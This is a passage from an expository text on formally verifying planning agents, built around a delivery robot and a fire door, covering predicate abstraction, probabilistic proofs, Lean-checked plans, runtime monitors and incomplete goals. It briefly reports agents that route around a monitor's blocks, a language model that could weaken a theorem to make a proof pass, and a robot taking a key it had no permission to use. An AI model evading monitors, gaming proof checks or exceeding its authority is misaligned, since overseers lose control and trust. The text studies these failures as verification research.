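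The cave-diving result shows that such a proof can guarantee little for an agent that decides each action as it acts. In the one-diver version, a diver who runs out of oxygen inside the cave cannot swim, so a run that breaks the safety property can never reach the surface. The proof therefore shows only that any diver who returns did not run out of oxygen inside the cave. This is useful for a planner, which will never return a plan in which the diver drowns, but an agent deciding as it swims could still run out of oxygen in the cave.

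The data-buffer example has a similar problem. Spin checked that five data-producing activities take place, which was also the planner's goal, so a goal-constrained check could not fail. But an agent that empties the buffer too early and then cannot finish has made the mistake that Spin found.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that language-model agents often fail to reach the goal. A more suitable property for such agents counts any unsafe state before the goal as a violation, even if the agent never reaches the goal. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues define safety this way in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* and call it a reach-avoid property. By this definition, the robot's three-action sequence is a genuine counterexample if the agent might take those actions.

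### Proofs about a learned policy

Whether an agent might take those actions depends on its policy, so a proof about the agent has to cover the policy's choices as well as the domain model. For a small problem, a tester can run the policy from every starting state and list every state it reaches. Larger problems have too many states for this, especially if actions can have several outcomes.

Predicate abstraction reduces the number of states by grouping those with the same answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, called predicates. For the delivery robot, the predicates "the door is open" and "the robot is in B or C" are enough to express the manager's rule. They divide the 896 states into four groups of 224. The unsafe group is the one with the door open and the robot in A or D.

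The verifier then draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy would take the robot from at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. The resulting graph is an over-approximation, which means it includes everything the policy can do but may include sequences the policy can never complete, since consecutive arrows may depend on different states in the same group. If no chain of arrows leads from the starting states to the unsafe group, the policy is safe. If a chain does, it may be real or spurious.

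Suppose a neural network has learned to deliver parcel 1. It never picks up parcel 2, and it closes the door before leaving B or C unless the robot is in C carrying parcel 2 with the door open. In that situation, which never came up in training, the network moves the robot to D and leaves the door open.

With the two predicates above, the verifier finds a chain to the unsafe group. The robot enters B with the door closed, opens the door and leaves for D. But the last arrow exists only because of states in which the robot carries parcel 2, and a robot that starts without parcel 2 never reaches those states.

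The verifier can remove this spurious chain by adding a third predicate, "the robot carries parcel 2". Each of the four groups then splits into a group of 32 states and a group of 192. If the door starts closed and the robot starts without parcel 2, no chain of arrows now leads to an unsafe group. This proves the policy safe from 384 starting states at once.

The verifier repeats these steps until it finds either a proof or a real counterexample, a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A chain can be spurious because no sequence of actions follows it in the domain model or, as here, because the policy would choose a different action. In the second case, the verifier compares a state the policy actually reaches with the state that justified the arrow, and adds a predicate that is true in only one of them.

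Drawing the arrows takes the most computation. For each possible arrow, the verifier has to determine whether there is any state in the first group where the network chooses an action that leads to the second. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann write this as constraints and give them to a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy them all. Each neuron in their networks outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger, so each one adds a choice between two cases.

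To save time, the verifier first lets the state variables take fractional values, so it can use a faster solver built for neural networks. If this easier problem has no solution, there is no arrow. If the solution consists of whole numbers, there is an arrow. If the solution includes a fractional value, such as a truck at position 2.5, the verifier solves the problem twice more, once with the position at most 2 and once with it at least 3.

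The networks in the 2022 experiments were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Each verification run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. People still had to supply the predicates, and automatic refinement for policies followed in 2023. The results varied a great deal between problems:

- In Blocksworld, with six or eight blocks, the method proved the policies safe from all starting states, using groups that ignored the cost of moving each block.
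- In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states safe.
- In Racetrack, where a car must avoid walls, it proved nothing until there were enough predicates to distinguish every single state. Simply listing the states the policy could reach took less than a second there, although this ran out of memory on every other problem.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann also tried bounded model checking, which looks for an unsafe run of one step, then two, and so on, using a copy of the network for each step. It found short unsafe runs in some problems. In a transport problem, finding a one-step unsafe run took 57 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and 5.7 hours with 32. In Blocksworld, it had checked runs of only four to six steps when it reached the time limit.

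Restricting the analysis to a fixed policy sometimes made verification easier, because a policy reaches far fewer states than the domain model allows. For larger sets of predicates, Vinzent and colleagues built the abstraction faster with the network than without it. They note that this may depend on their networks being small.

Developers can also choose policies that are easier to verify. Jain and colleagues trained tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, to imitate neural policies. The ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural policies and performed about as well on the benchmarks.

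A policy can be proved safe without completing its task, like the robot that never moves. In the 2022 experiments, a run ended if the network picked an action that was impossible in the current state, so a policy that got stuck immediately could count as safe.

### Proofs with probabilities

If an action can fail, a rule such as the manager's may be impossible to guarantee, and the most a verifier can then prove is an upper limit on the probability of breaking it. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to such cases. A policy is unsafe if, from some starting state, the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a limit the user chooses. If the model allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities, the verifier assumes the ones that make reaching an unsafe state most likely.

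A counterexample is then a set of runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit. Suppose the fire door has a weak latch and springs open with a probability of 1% each time the robot moves out to A or D. The robot has to take two parcels from A to D, so it moves out to D, back to A and to D again. The door can first spring open on any of these three moves, with probabilities of 1%, 0.99% and about 0.98%. If the limit is 2.5%, no two of these failing runs exceed it together, but all three add up to about 2.97%, so the counterexample consists of all three.

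Grouping states can make such sums too high, because two unsafe runs may begin in the same group but in different actual states. For example, parcel 3 may start in A in one run and in D in the other. The robot can start in only one of these states, so the verifier must not add the two probabilities. It must find the largest total for any single starting state, and split the group if the apparent violation came from combining runs with different starting states.

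The tool can also compute upper and lower bounds on the probability automatically, by repeating the check with different limits. Vinzent and colleagues report that it found informative bounds on probabilistic versions of the earlier benchmarks, and that handling probabilities added little to the computation needed to build the abstraction. Established probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of the same problems. However, this first comparison used straightforward translations of the networks into the checkers' languages, and the checkers might do better with more careful translations.

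### Programs proved correct for every task

The hand proof about the fire door worked for any number of parcels because it used the structure of the actions instead of listing states. A proof of this kind can also show that a program solves every task in a domain, returning a plan for any initial state and goal. Planning researchers call such a program a generalised plan. For the robot, it might be to fetch each parcel in turn, opening the door whenever it is in the way.

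Until recently, people mostly had to prove such programs correct by hand, and automatic proofs worked only for simple cases. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, write both the program and the proof. They used Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A small trusted part of Lean, its kernel, checks every step. The procedure was as follows:

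1. A conventional program translates the PDDL domain into Lean.
2. The language model writes the planning program, starting from a strategy in pseudocode that the researchers have already checked.
3. The program solves six small tasks, and VAL checks the plans. If any of them fails, the model tries again.
4. The model writes a proof that, for every permitted initial state and goal, the program returns a plan whose actions are all applicable and whose last state meets the goal.
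5. Lean checks the proof and returns any errors to the model for correction.

This worked for 12 of 13 standard domains. The model wrote the proof as a whole for seven of them. For the other five, it first wrote an outline and then proved the pieces one by one. Producing a program and its proof took between 9 and 54 minutes per domain. The model never completed a proof for the remaining domain, which involved transport, although its program solved every task in two sets from a planning competition. That program may well be correct, but the only evidence is that it passed those tests.

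Nobody has to trust the language model, because Lean's kernel rejects wrong proofs. The model could still change the theorem into an easier one or add an unjustified assumption, so Stein and colleagues check that the final file contains the exact theorem they asked for, relies only on Lean's standard axioms, and does not redefine any notation. They also rebuild and recheck the whole file from scratch.

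People still have to specify the permitted tasks correctly. In one domain, a man must tighten nuts with spanners that each work only once, and he can never walk back the way he came. No program can solve a task with fewer spanners than nuts, so the researchers wrote a constraint that excludes these tasks. If a user's constraints exclude tasks that occur in practice, the proof does not cover those tasks. If the constraints contradict each other, no task satisfies them all, so the theorem is true of any program.

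Lean also doesn't check the program that translates PDDL into Lean. The paper argues that the translation preserves the meaning of the domain, but an error in the translator could result in a correct proof about the wrong domain. The manager's rule about the fire door would need a separate theorem.

### Model checking the Remote Agent

The clearest case of a formal method finding a fault that mattered comes from the Remote Agent. Its executive, a component separate from the planner, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. Before the flight, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center translated part of the executive into a model for Spin and found five errors.

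One of them depended on timing. Suppose one task in the delivery robot's software has to wait until the door is closed. It checks the door, finds it open and prepares to sleep until a signal arrives. Between the check and the sleep, the door closes and another task sends the signal. The first task isn't waiting yet, so it misses the signal and then sleeps forever. Programmers can prevent this by making the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other task can interrupt.

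Ordinary tests easily miss such an error because it appears only if two events happen in the wrong order within a very short time. A model checker tries every order, but Havelund's team had modelled only part of the executive. In May 1999, during the flight, the executive deadlocked and failed to turn off the ion engine when the plan required it. The cause was the same kind of timing error, in a part of the code that nobody had model-checked.

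No check of the planner's domain model could have found this fault, because the fault was not in the plan. Jilk (2016) argues more generally in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that a proof covering only the component that decides what to do shows that the agent's decisions are good, but what the agent does also depends on everything between that component and the motors.

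### What computers can decide

Even when the model is complete, the search may be too large. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists for a classical planning task is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. Researchers know of no method that solves all such problems quickly, and most believe that none exists. The same result applies to checking a safety property, because a planner finds a counterexample by taking a violation of the property as its goal.

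Verification can be hard because a short description can define an enormous number of states. A domain model with 300 independent yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But Bylander's result is about the worst case, and many models have a structure that makes a proof easy, as in the two-step argument about the fire door.

Jilk argues for a more fundamental limit with a theorem that no procedure can determine, for every agent, whether it always meets a given behavioural standard. He models an agent as a program that picks each action based on everything it has perceived and done so far, and a standard as the set of histories that count as good. He assumes that the standard forbids something and that the agent always has at least one good action available.

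The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. For example, for any program X, we can build a delivery robot that waits in B with the door open and simulates one step of X each turn. If X ever finishes, the robot moves to A and leaves the door open. This robot obeys the manager's rule if and only if X runs forever. A procedure that could verify every robot could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

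The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every agent, but a developer needs a proof for only one. Jilk concedes this and gives the example of an agent that never does anything, which is easy to prove harmless. In a more interesting example, Stein and colleagues had the language model write a program together with a proof, rather than trying to decide whether an arbitrary planning program was correct. The model succeeded in 12 of 13 cases.

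The theorem also requires an agent with unlimited memory. If the robot's policy is a table with 896 entries, a computer can check every entry. A language model with a fixed context length and no outside storage is also finite, but it has too many possible contexts to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible full-length contexts.

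Jilk's other objections are practical and apply more strongly to present-day agents. A proof about a program's code applies only to that version of the code, so developers would need a new proof after every change. If the agent learns, the proof has to cover everything it might learn.

His own suggestion avoids much of this difficulty. A separate program, which he calls a deontological governor, checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that breaks the rules with one that conforms. Developers would have to prove only the governor correct, and could then change or retrain the agent without a new proof.

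For the delivery robot, the governor would block any move from B to A or from C to D while the door is open. This enforces, while the robot runs, the same precondition that the engineer added to the domain model earlier. The same two-step proof applies whether a planner, a neural network or a language model chooses the actions, and it includes runs that never deliver anything. The robot always has a permitted action because it can close the door from either B or C.

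According to Jilk, a computer must be able to decide whether an action follows the governor's rules, the rules must forbid the agent to tamper with the governor, and developers must revise the rules whenever they change the agent's sensors or motors. For an agent with general abilities, he doubts that anyone could write rules about actions that guarantee good results in the physical world. The fire-door rule is much simpler, but the governor could still let the robot leave while the door is open if the door sensor is faulty.

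## When the domain model is wrong

Every proof about the delivery robot so far has been about its domain model. Whether the results also hold in the building depends on how the building differs from the model. Some modeling errors make valid plans fail but leave safety proofs intact, while others invalidate the safety proofs but still let the plans succeed.

### What different errors do

Suppose the engineer forgets to specify that the door must be open before the robot can move between B and C. A planner will leave out opening the door and return a five-action plan. VAL accepts the plan because it checks against the same model, but in the building the robot runs into the closed door on its third action. People usually notice a missing precondition like this the first time a plan fails.

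An extra precondition is harder to notice because it removes plans that would have worked. In the faulty model where the robot cannot open the door from C, the robot is stuck in C or D behind the closed door in 224 of the 896 states. If a planner is asked to fetch a parcel from A in one of those states, it wrongly reports that no plan exists, but nothing crashes.

If the model omits an effect of an action, validation can miss harm that the plan causes. Suppose the fire door swings into B and crushes any parcel there, but in the model, opening the door changes only the door. If parcel 2 is in B, the six-action plan destroys it, but VAL's simulation ends with parcel 2 still in B. Something similar happened in 2026, when several security evaluations of AI agents took place in environments that were supposed to be isolated. The environments had live connections to real systems, so the agents'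 attacks had effects that the testers had not expected.

Effects also include the facts that an action makes false. If the engineer forgets to specify that a robot is no longer empty-handed after picking up a parcel, the robot in the model can carry all three parcels at once. The planner then produces a plan that delivers them from A to D in ten actions, though a robot that carries one at a time needs 22. An engineer could catch this error with an invariant, a condition that holds in every possible state, such as "the robot carries at most one parcel". McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017), in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*, observe that PDDL cannot express much of this knowledge, so engineers must write it in another formal language.

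A model can also be too coarse. The real door can be shut but unlatched, so that a draught may push it open, but the model has only "open" and "closed". Sometimes the language cannot express a requirement. If the manager allows the door to stay open for at most 30 seconds, basic PDDL cannot represent the rule because its actions have no duration. McCluskey and colleagues call a language adequate if it can represent the requirements in enough detail for a complete model.

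Planning would be infeasible without leaving out detail, and doing so is often harmless. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) use an earlier definition of when a coarse model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one. Under this definition, if a sequence of coarse actions is executable and achieves some condition, at least one detailed version of that sequence must also be executable and achieve the same condition.

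For the robot, one coarse action, "go through the door", might stand for opening the door, moving through it and closing it again. Plans that use this action can still work when the robot carries out the detailed steps. But the coarse model has no state in which the door is open, so a model checker would prove that the door never opens. A sound abstraction preserves what holds after each coarse action, so it doesn't guarantee a safety property that must hold at every moment of the run.

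### When a proof carries over

Let M(s, a) be the set of states that can follow action a in state s according to the model, and let W(s, a) be the set that can follow it in the building. Either set is empty if the robot cannot take the action.

A safety proof carries over if the model allows everything that can happen in the building:

W(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a)

for every state the agent might reach and every action it might take there. The real starting state must also be one that the proof covers. Every real run is then a run of the model too, and the proof has shown that no run of the model contains a bad state. The model may allow things that never happen in the building. These can cause false alarms, but they can't make the proof wrong.

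A guarantee that a plan reaches its goal needs a different condition. Whenever the model allows an action, the robot must be able to take it, and any result must be one the model predicts. In symbols, if M(s, a) is not empty, then W(s, a) is not empty and W(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a). The robot may also be able to take actions in the building that the model lacks, since the plan doesn't use them.

The next table applies both conditions to a model with only one kind of error.

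| Error | Will a valid plan work in the building? | Will a safety proof hold in the building? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | It may fail | Yes, if a failed attempt changes nothing |
| Extra precondition | Yes | It may fail |
| Missing effect | It may fail | It may fail |
| Too coarse | Yes, if every coarse plan has a working detailed version | It may fail for events within a coarse action |

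The proviso in the first row matters for a physical robot. If the robot stops at the closed door, safety proofs still hold despite the missing precondition. But if it rams and damages the door, the attempt has an effect that the model omits.

The second row applies to the earlier proof of the manager's rule, which relied on an added precondition that the door be closed before the robot leaves for A or D. That precondition is false of the real building, because the robot can drive out of C whether the door is open or closed. The proof is still useful for a planner that uses the model, or for an agent with a governor that blocks the forbidden moves, but it proves nothing about a policy that sends commands straight to the motors.

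A planner's finding that no plan exists holds in the real world under the same condition as a safety proof, because both are claims about everything that could happen. Testers who excuse an agent's failure because a planner found the task impossible are therefore assuming that the model has no preconditions that the real actions lack.

Researchers who study learning models from data make the same distinction. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) calls a model safe if an agent can execute its plans and reach the goal. It calls a model complete if the model has a plan whenever one exists in reality, though the model's plans may fail. This meaning of "complete" is weaker than the one McCluskey and colleagues use.

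### A latch that catches 98 times in 100

The fifth action in the seven-action plan is to close the door from C. In the model, this always leaves the door closed. Suppose the real latch catches only 98 times in 100, and the door otherwise drifts open again.

The proof of the manager's rule is still correct for the model. But if the robot carries out the plan without checking the door, and failures are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 deliveries ends with the door open is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Further proofs from the same model would not reveal these failures, and neither would a million deliveries in a simulator built from it. Testing in the building would probably reveal one within about 150 deliveries, in line with the 3/n rule.

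The engineer could correct the model by giving "close the door" two possible outcomes, open and closed. If the model keeps the rule that the robot may leave B or C for the outer rooms only when the door is closed, the safety proof holds again, because the robot has to stay and try again if the door drifts open. But no fixed sequence of actions is now guaranteed to deliver the parcel. The robot needs an instruction to keep closing the door until it stays closed, which takes 1.02 attempts on average. If the latch breaks completely, the rule will keep the robot in C forever.

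If the robot makes at most three attempts and then leaves regardless, the chance that it leaves the door open falls to 0.02³, or eight in a million deliveries. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because a bent latch that fails once is likely to fail the next two times as well.

This also depends on whether the robot can detect the failure. If the door rests against its frame and drifts open a minute later, the sensor will read "closed" and the robot will leave. The model then needs a third door state, shut but unlatched, and the robot needs a sensor that can detect it.

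### How good generated models are

Writing a domain model by hand is slow, so researchers have asked language models to do it. The resulting domain models usually run, but they may not describe the intended situation.

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine simple games with known rules in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. The team wrote a reference model of each game's players, states, actions and probabilities, then asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to model each game three times. Of the 135 resulting game models, 134 passed a mechanical audit of matters such as whether the probabilities added up to one, but only 28 matched the reference exactly.

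The team also scored partial agreement from 0 to 1, based on how much of the reference a generated model reproduced and how much of the generated model the reference justified. The mean was 0.366. Most of the errors were additions. One reference game had two bid levels, and the case explicitly ruled out inventing more, but a model written by Claude Opus 5 had four bid levels and 101 states in all, so a planner using it would be solving a different game. All 135 models passed a separate automatic checklist of expected content, so the checklist would not have revealed these errors.

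A mismatch with the reference is not always a mistake. Agreement varied more between games than between language models, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that some descriptions allow several reasonable domain models. Their score also penalises harmless differences in the level of detail, though it leaves out any difference more than three steps from the start. They switched off the language models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered the results, and did not measure how the differences affected the plans. The study is strong evidence that passing a mechanical audit is a poor indicator of fidelity, and weaker evidence about how many of the generated models would have been useless.

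The pattern mostly reversed for nine open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources. Four of the five language models left out much of what the researchers expected. GPT-5.6 Sol's domain models contained 21% of the expected features, though 77% of what they contained was justified. Omissions like these are the greater danger for a safety proof, because the proof can't cover a person or an outcome missing from the domain model.

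Work on PDDL has run into the same gap. *Planetarium*, a 2024 benchmark for translating descriptions into PDDL, was an early attempt to measure it, but it covered only three small, well-known domains. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. They regard writing specifications as the bottleneck for verifying language-model agents, but they treat most of the field's main findings, including those on translation, cautiously because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

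A planner's success in a domain model is a poor substitute for checking that the model describes the domain correctly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, had language models write 30 domain models for drones, covering tasks such as delivery and inspection. With the best method, a planner could solve 95.19% of the test problems in the generated models. Huang and colleagues warn that this shows only that a planner can find a sequence of actions, not that a drone could carry it out.

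### Running each model's plans in the other

To test whether the generated models had the right meaning, Huang and colleagues checked plans from each one in a hand-written reference model, and plans from the reference model in each generated one. The reference model's plans consistently passed more often than the generated models' plans did, so the generated models seem to have been too permissive more often than too strict.

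Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, turn the two directions into a score. For one problem, let P be a set of plans from the reference model and P′ a set from the generated model. Then

score = ½ (share of P that is valid in the generated model + share of P′ that is valid in the reference model).

If the generated model has no plans, the second share counts as zero. A low first share suggests that the generated model is too restrictive, and a low second share suggests that it is too permissive.

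The robot's usual delivery can be scored using one shortest plan from each model. If the generated model lacks the condition that the door must be open, the reference model's six-action plan works in the generated model, but the generated model's five-action plan fails in the reference model. The score is ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, and a failure in this direction indicates that the generated model is too permissive.

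If the generated model instead prevents the robot from opening the door from C, both models produce the six-action plan and the score is a perfect 1. The robot starts in A and opens the door from B, so this delivery never triggers the fault. A larger set of plans would include some in which the robot closes the door from C and opens it again, and these would lower the score. As with any test suite, a perfect score covers only the behaviour that the chosen problems and plans use.

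Oswald and colleagues used five evaluation problems per domain, with up to 100 plans for each. They tested three language models on eight domains, with 20 runs per domain. Without feedback, gpt-5-mini scored 54% on average and reached a perfect score in 17 of 160 runs. They then tried two kinds of feedback:

- **Failed plans.** The language model learns that a plan known to work in the reference model fails in its own, and at which action. This can expose an extra precondition or a missing effect.
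- **Landmarks.** A landmark here is a set of actions of which every plan must include at least one. "Open the door" is a landmark for the robot's usual delivery, so a generated model whose plan skips that step must be wrong.

With feedback, gpt-5-mini averaged 72% at best and had at most 35 perfect runs out of 160. The smaller gpt-5-nano had up to 46. Neither kind of feedback was best in every domain, and combining them helped in some domains and hurt in others. With both kinds and a search over which message to send next, gpt-5-mini produced at least one perfect model for every domain. This is useful only if someone can identify the perfect model among the 20 attempts, which in the experiment required the reference model. The language models tested were small or older, so the rates may be higher for the best systems of late 2026.

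A team that wants a new model of a building has no reference model to compare it with. With little effort, it can still run recordings of successful deliveries through the model to check that the model allows them. To check that the model's plans work in the building, the team has to send the robot to carry them out, which is slower and carries some risk if the door might crush a parcel.

### Repairing a model

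When a model turns out to be wrong, engineers can change it by hand or automatically. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, defines model repair as refining a given model until it satisfies a set of constraints. A constraint might be that a certain problem has a solution, that a certain plan works, or that a plan that failed in the real environment also fails in the model.

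Suppose the model does not allow the robot to open the door from C, but someone sees the robot do so to fetch a parcel from B. A repair must make this observed plan valid. One repair lets the robot open the door from either B or C. Another removes the condition on the robot's position, so the model also lets it open the door from A or D. Both repairs make the plan valid, but only one is right. Seeing the robot fail to open the door from D would rule out the second.

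Many different repairs usually satisfy the same constraints, and Bercher and colleagues regard how to choose between them as an important and neglected research question. Repair methods often favour the smallest change, but the engineer's first draft may be far from an accurate model of the building.

In principle, constraints can also be general properties. Bercher and colleagues suggest requiring that no truck is ever in two places at once, though they knew of no repair method that could establish such a property. Repairing the model to satisfy the manager's rule would be risky, because the simplest repair is to forbid the robot to leave C with the door open, which changes the model but not the building. A constraint improves the model if it describes how the building works, but a rule about how people want the robot to behave has to be enforced by something, such as a governor.

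### Planning around known doubts

An engineer may know which parts of a domain model are uncertain without being able to resolve them. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) describes a method in which the engineer marks uncertain preconditions and effects as possible. Each possible entry is either real or not, so a model with k of them represents 2ᵏ complete models, which the paper calls completions. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal.

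Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether the robot's arm must be free to open the door, or whether it must be free to close it. With two uncertain preconditions, the domain model has four possible completions. The goal is to have parcel 1 in D and the door closed.

| Plan | Actions | Completions in which it works | Robustness if each doubt has probability ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the parcel throughout | 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
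| Put the parcel down to open the door | 9 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Put it down to open and again to close | 11 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The more robust plan is four actions longer, and Nguyen and colleagues expect this trade-off to be common. The robustness figures also depend on the probabilities the engineer assigns. If each precondition has only a 10% chance of being real, the seven-action plan already has a robustness of 0.81. In another of the paper's examples, which has three doubtful entries, a plan works in six of eight completions and has a robustness of 0.75, but this falls to 0.55 if the engineer thinks one of the doubtful preconditions is 90% likely.

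With 20 doubtful entries there are 1,048,576 completions, too many to check one at a time for every candidate plan. Nguyen and colleagues therefore translate the problem into one that an existing planner can handle. Each doubtful entry becomes a hidden fact that is true or false from the start and never changes, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least the required probability.

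The calculation assumes that the doubts are independent. If both arise from the robot's arm, then probably either both are correct or neither is, and in that case the nine-action plan is no more robust than the seven-action one. Nguyen and colleagues note that their approach could be adapted to such cases.

It also assumes that one of the completions is the true model. None of them matches a latch that fails twice in 100 attempts, because in any one completion closing the door either always works or never does. The completions also omit any effect the engineer never suspected, such as the door crushing parcels, so a plan with a robustness of 1 is protected only against the uncertainties the engineer listed.

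### Learning a model from observed runs

A program can infer the model from recordings of the robot at work instead of relying on an engineer. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) introduced a conservative way to do this, which began a family of methods that aim for safe models.

A conservative learner treats anything that might be a precondition as one until a recording shows otherwise. If the robot has picked up parcel 1 in A several times, always with the door closed, the learner keeps "the door is closed" as a precondition of that action. It drops the condition after the first recording of a pick-up with the door open. The learned model starts with far too many preconditions and loses them as evidence comes in, so its plans work but it may miss many others that would also work.

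This guarantee holds only if every relevant fact appears in the recordings and every action has a predictable effect. The faulty latch violates the second requirement, and the recordings may not show the fault. There is a 67% chance that 20 recorded closings all succeed, in which case the door in the learned model always stays closed after it is shut.

A model that is safe for planning can be misleading for verification. Suppose that in every recording, a careful robot closed the door before leaving C. The learner then keeps "the door is closed" as a precondition for moving from C to D. If the recorded robots were equally careful when leaving B, a model checker will find that the learned model satisfies the manager's rule. But the rule holds in the model only because of how the recorded robots behaved, and nothing in the building prevents the robot from breaking it.

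To check safety, an engineer needs a complete model, which errs in the other direction by keeping every behaviour that the evidence has not ruled out. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* describes how to build both kinds of model from the same demonstrations. The complete model can also learn from failed attempts, such as the robot's failure to open the door from D. If the complete model contains no route to a bad state and the learner's assumptions hold, the real environment contains no such route either.

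### Monitoring the model while the robot runs

Repair, robust planning and learning are all meant to improve the model before the robot starts. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) assume that any model will differ from the real world somewhere. Their method checks whether the system, while running, still behaves as the verified model allows. They designed it for machines with continuous motion, but the idea also applies to discrete agents.

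Before the run, engineers prove that the model is safe. ModelPlex then automatically derives monitors from the model, along with a proof that the monitors are correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a monitor placed between the controller and the motors, which uses sensor data to compare each decision with the model. If a decision does not comply, the monitor replaces it with a safe fallback action. The controller can be unverified, as with Jilk's governor. Unlike the governor, ModelPlex also checks whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts.

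That second check determines whether the model contains a step from each measurement to the next. For the robot, it tests whether the new state belongs to M(s, a). This is the condition for carrying over a safety proof, and the check tests it on each step the robot takes instead of assuming it for all of them.

When the latch fails to catch, the model predicts a closed door and the sensor shows an open one. The monitor reports the difference while the robot is still in C, where the manager's rule allows the door to be open. A suitable fallback is to stay there and try again, or to call someone. But if the door springs open just as the robot enters D, the monitor can report the departure from the model only after the robot has broken the rule. Monitoring prevents harm only if the first departure is harmless and a safe response is still available.

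Monitoring also depends on what the sensors can measure. A monitor that reads only "open" or "closed" cannot detect that a door is shut but unlatched. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose state is only partly observable. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), some properties that engineers can verify in a model are impossible to monitor directly. A monitor's designers have to establish which facts it can observe, how much history it must keep, how it represents uncertainty and when it can reliably detect a violation.

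Dantas and colleagues judge run-time monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing safety for language-model agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. In another, on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Nobody has yet replicated the second result. If it holds up, a monitor for such agents has to cover the routes an agent might try after being blocked, and the domain model must include those routes.

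## When the goal leaves things out

Even if the engineer corrects the domain model so that it describes the building exactly, the planner will still leave the fire door open. The goal requires only that parcel 1 is in D, so a plan that leaves the door open satisfies it.

### What "parcel 1 in D" leaves free

A state of the building has five parts: the robot's position, the door, and the position of each of the three parcels. The goal fixes one of the five. It holds in 192 of the 896 states, and the door is open in 96 of those. A planner that minimises plan length ends in whichever of the 192 states it can reach with the fewest actions, so the share of deliveries that end with the door shut need not be close to half.

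From the usual start, it returns the six-action plan, which leaves the door open, because closing it would take a seventh action.

The same thing happens from most other starting states. Parcel 1 is somewhere other than D in 704 states. In 352 the door is already open, and closing it would take an extra action. In another 272 the door is closed, and the robot has to open it to fetch or deliver the parcel. The shortest plan keeps the door closed only from the remaining 80, where the robot and the parcel are already on D's side. The door therefore ends up open in 624 of the 704 cases, or 89%.

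If the real door closed by itself and the model included this, the same goal would produce plans that the manager accepts. The goal would be just as incomplete, but nobody would have a reason to notice.

### Four kinds of omission

A goal can leave out a condition on the final state, such as "the door is closed when the robot finishes". It can also leave out a condition on the steps before it, such as the manager's rule that the door may be open only while the robot is in B or C.

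The difference shows when the robot has to take parcels 1 and 2 from A to D. If the goal mentions only the parcels, the shortest plan has 14 actions and leaves the door open. Adding "the door is closed" to the goal gives a 15-action plan, but the robot closes the door only on its last trip, so the door stands open while the robot is in D and again while it is back in A. Following the manager's rule throughout takes 19 actions. The end condition is still needed with the rule, because if the robot has to take parcel 1 only as far as C, it can stop there with the door open and still obey the rule.

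Sometimes people would accept either of two outcomes, but their choice depends on how much of one they must give up to get the other. The manager might want the rule followed if that takes four extra actions, but not if it makes a parcel of medicine arrive an hour late. A goal that omits this trade-off gives the planner no basis for choosing.

A limit of authority restricts what the agent may decide for itself. Suppose room D is locked and the key is in the caretaker's drawer. The robot takes the key, delivers the parcel, locks the room and puts the key back. Every object is where it should be, and the robot broke no rule about the door, but it had no permission to open the drawer.

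PDDL3, a version of PDDL that adds conditions on whole plans, can express the first three kinds of omission once somebody has thought of them.

| What the goal lacks | Example | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| End condition | The door is closed at the end | Add the fact to the goal |
| Condition on the way | The door is open only while the robot is in B or C | Add a trajectory constraint with the operator "always" |
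| Trade-off | Following the rule is worth a few extra actions | Make the constraint a preference with a penalty |
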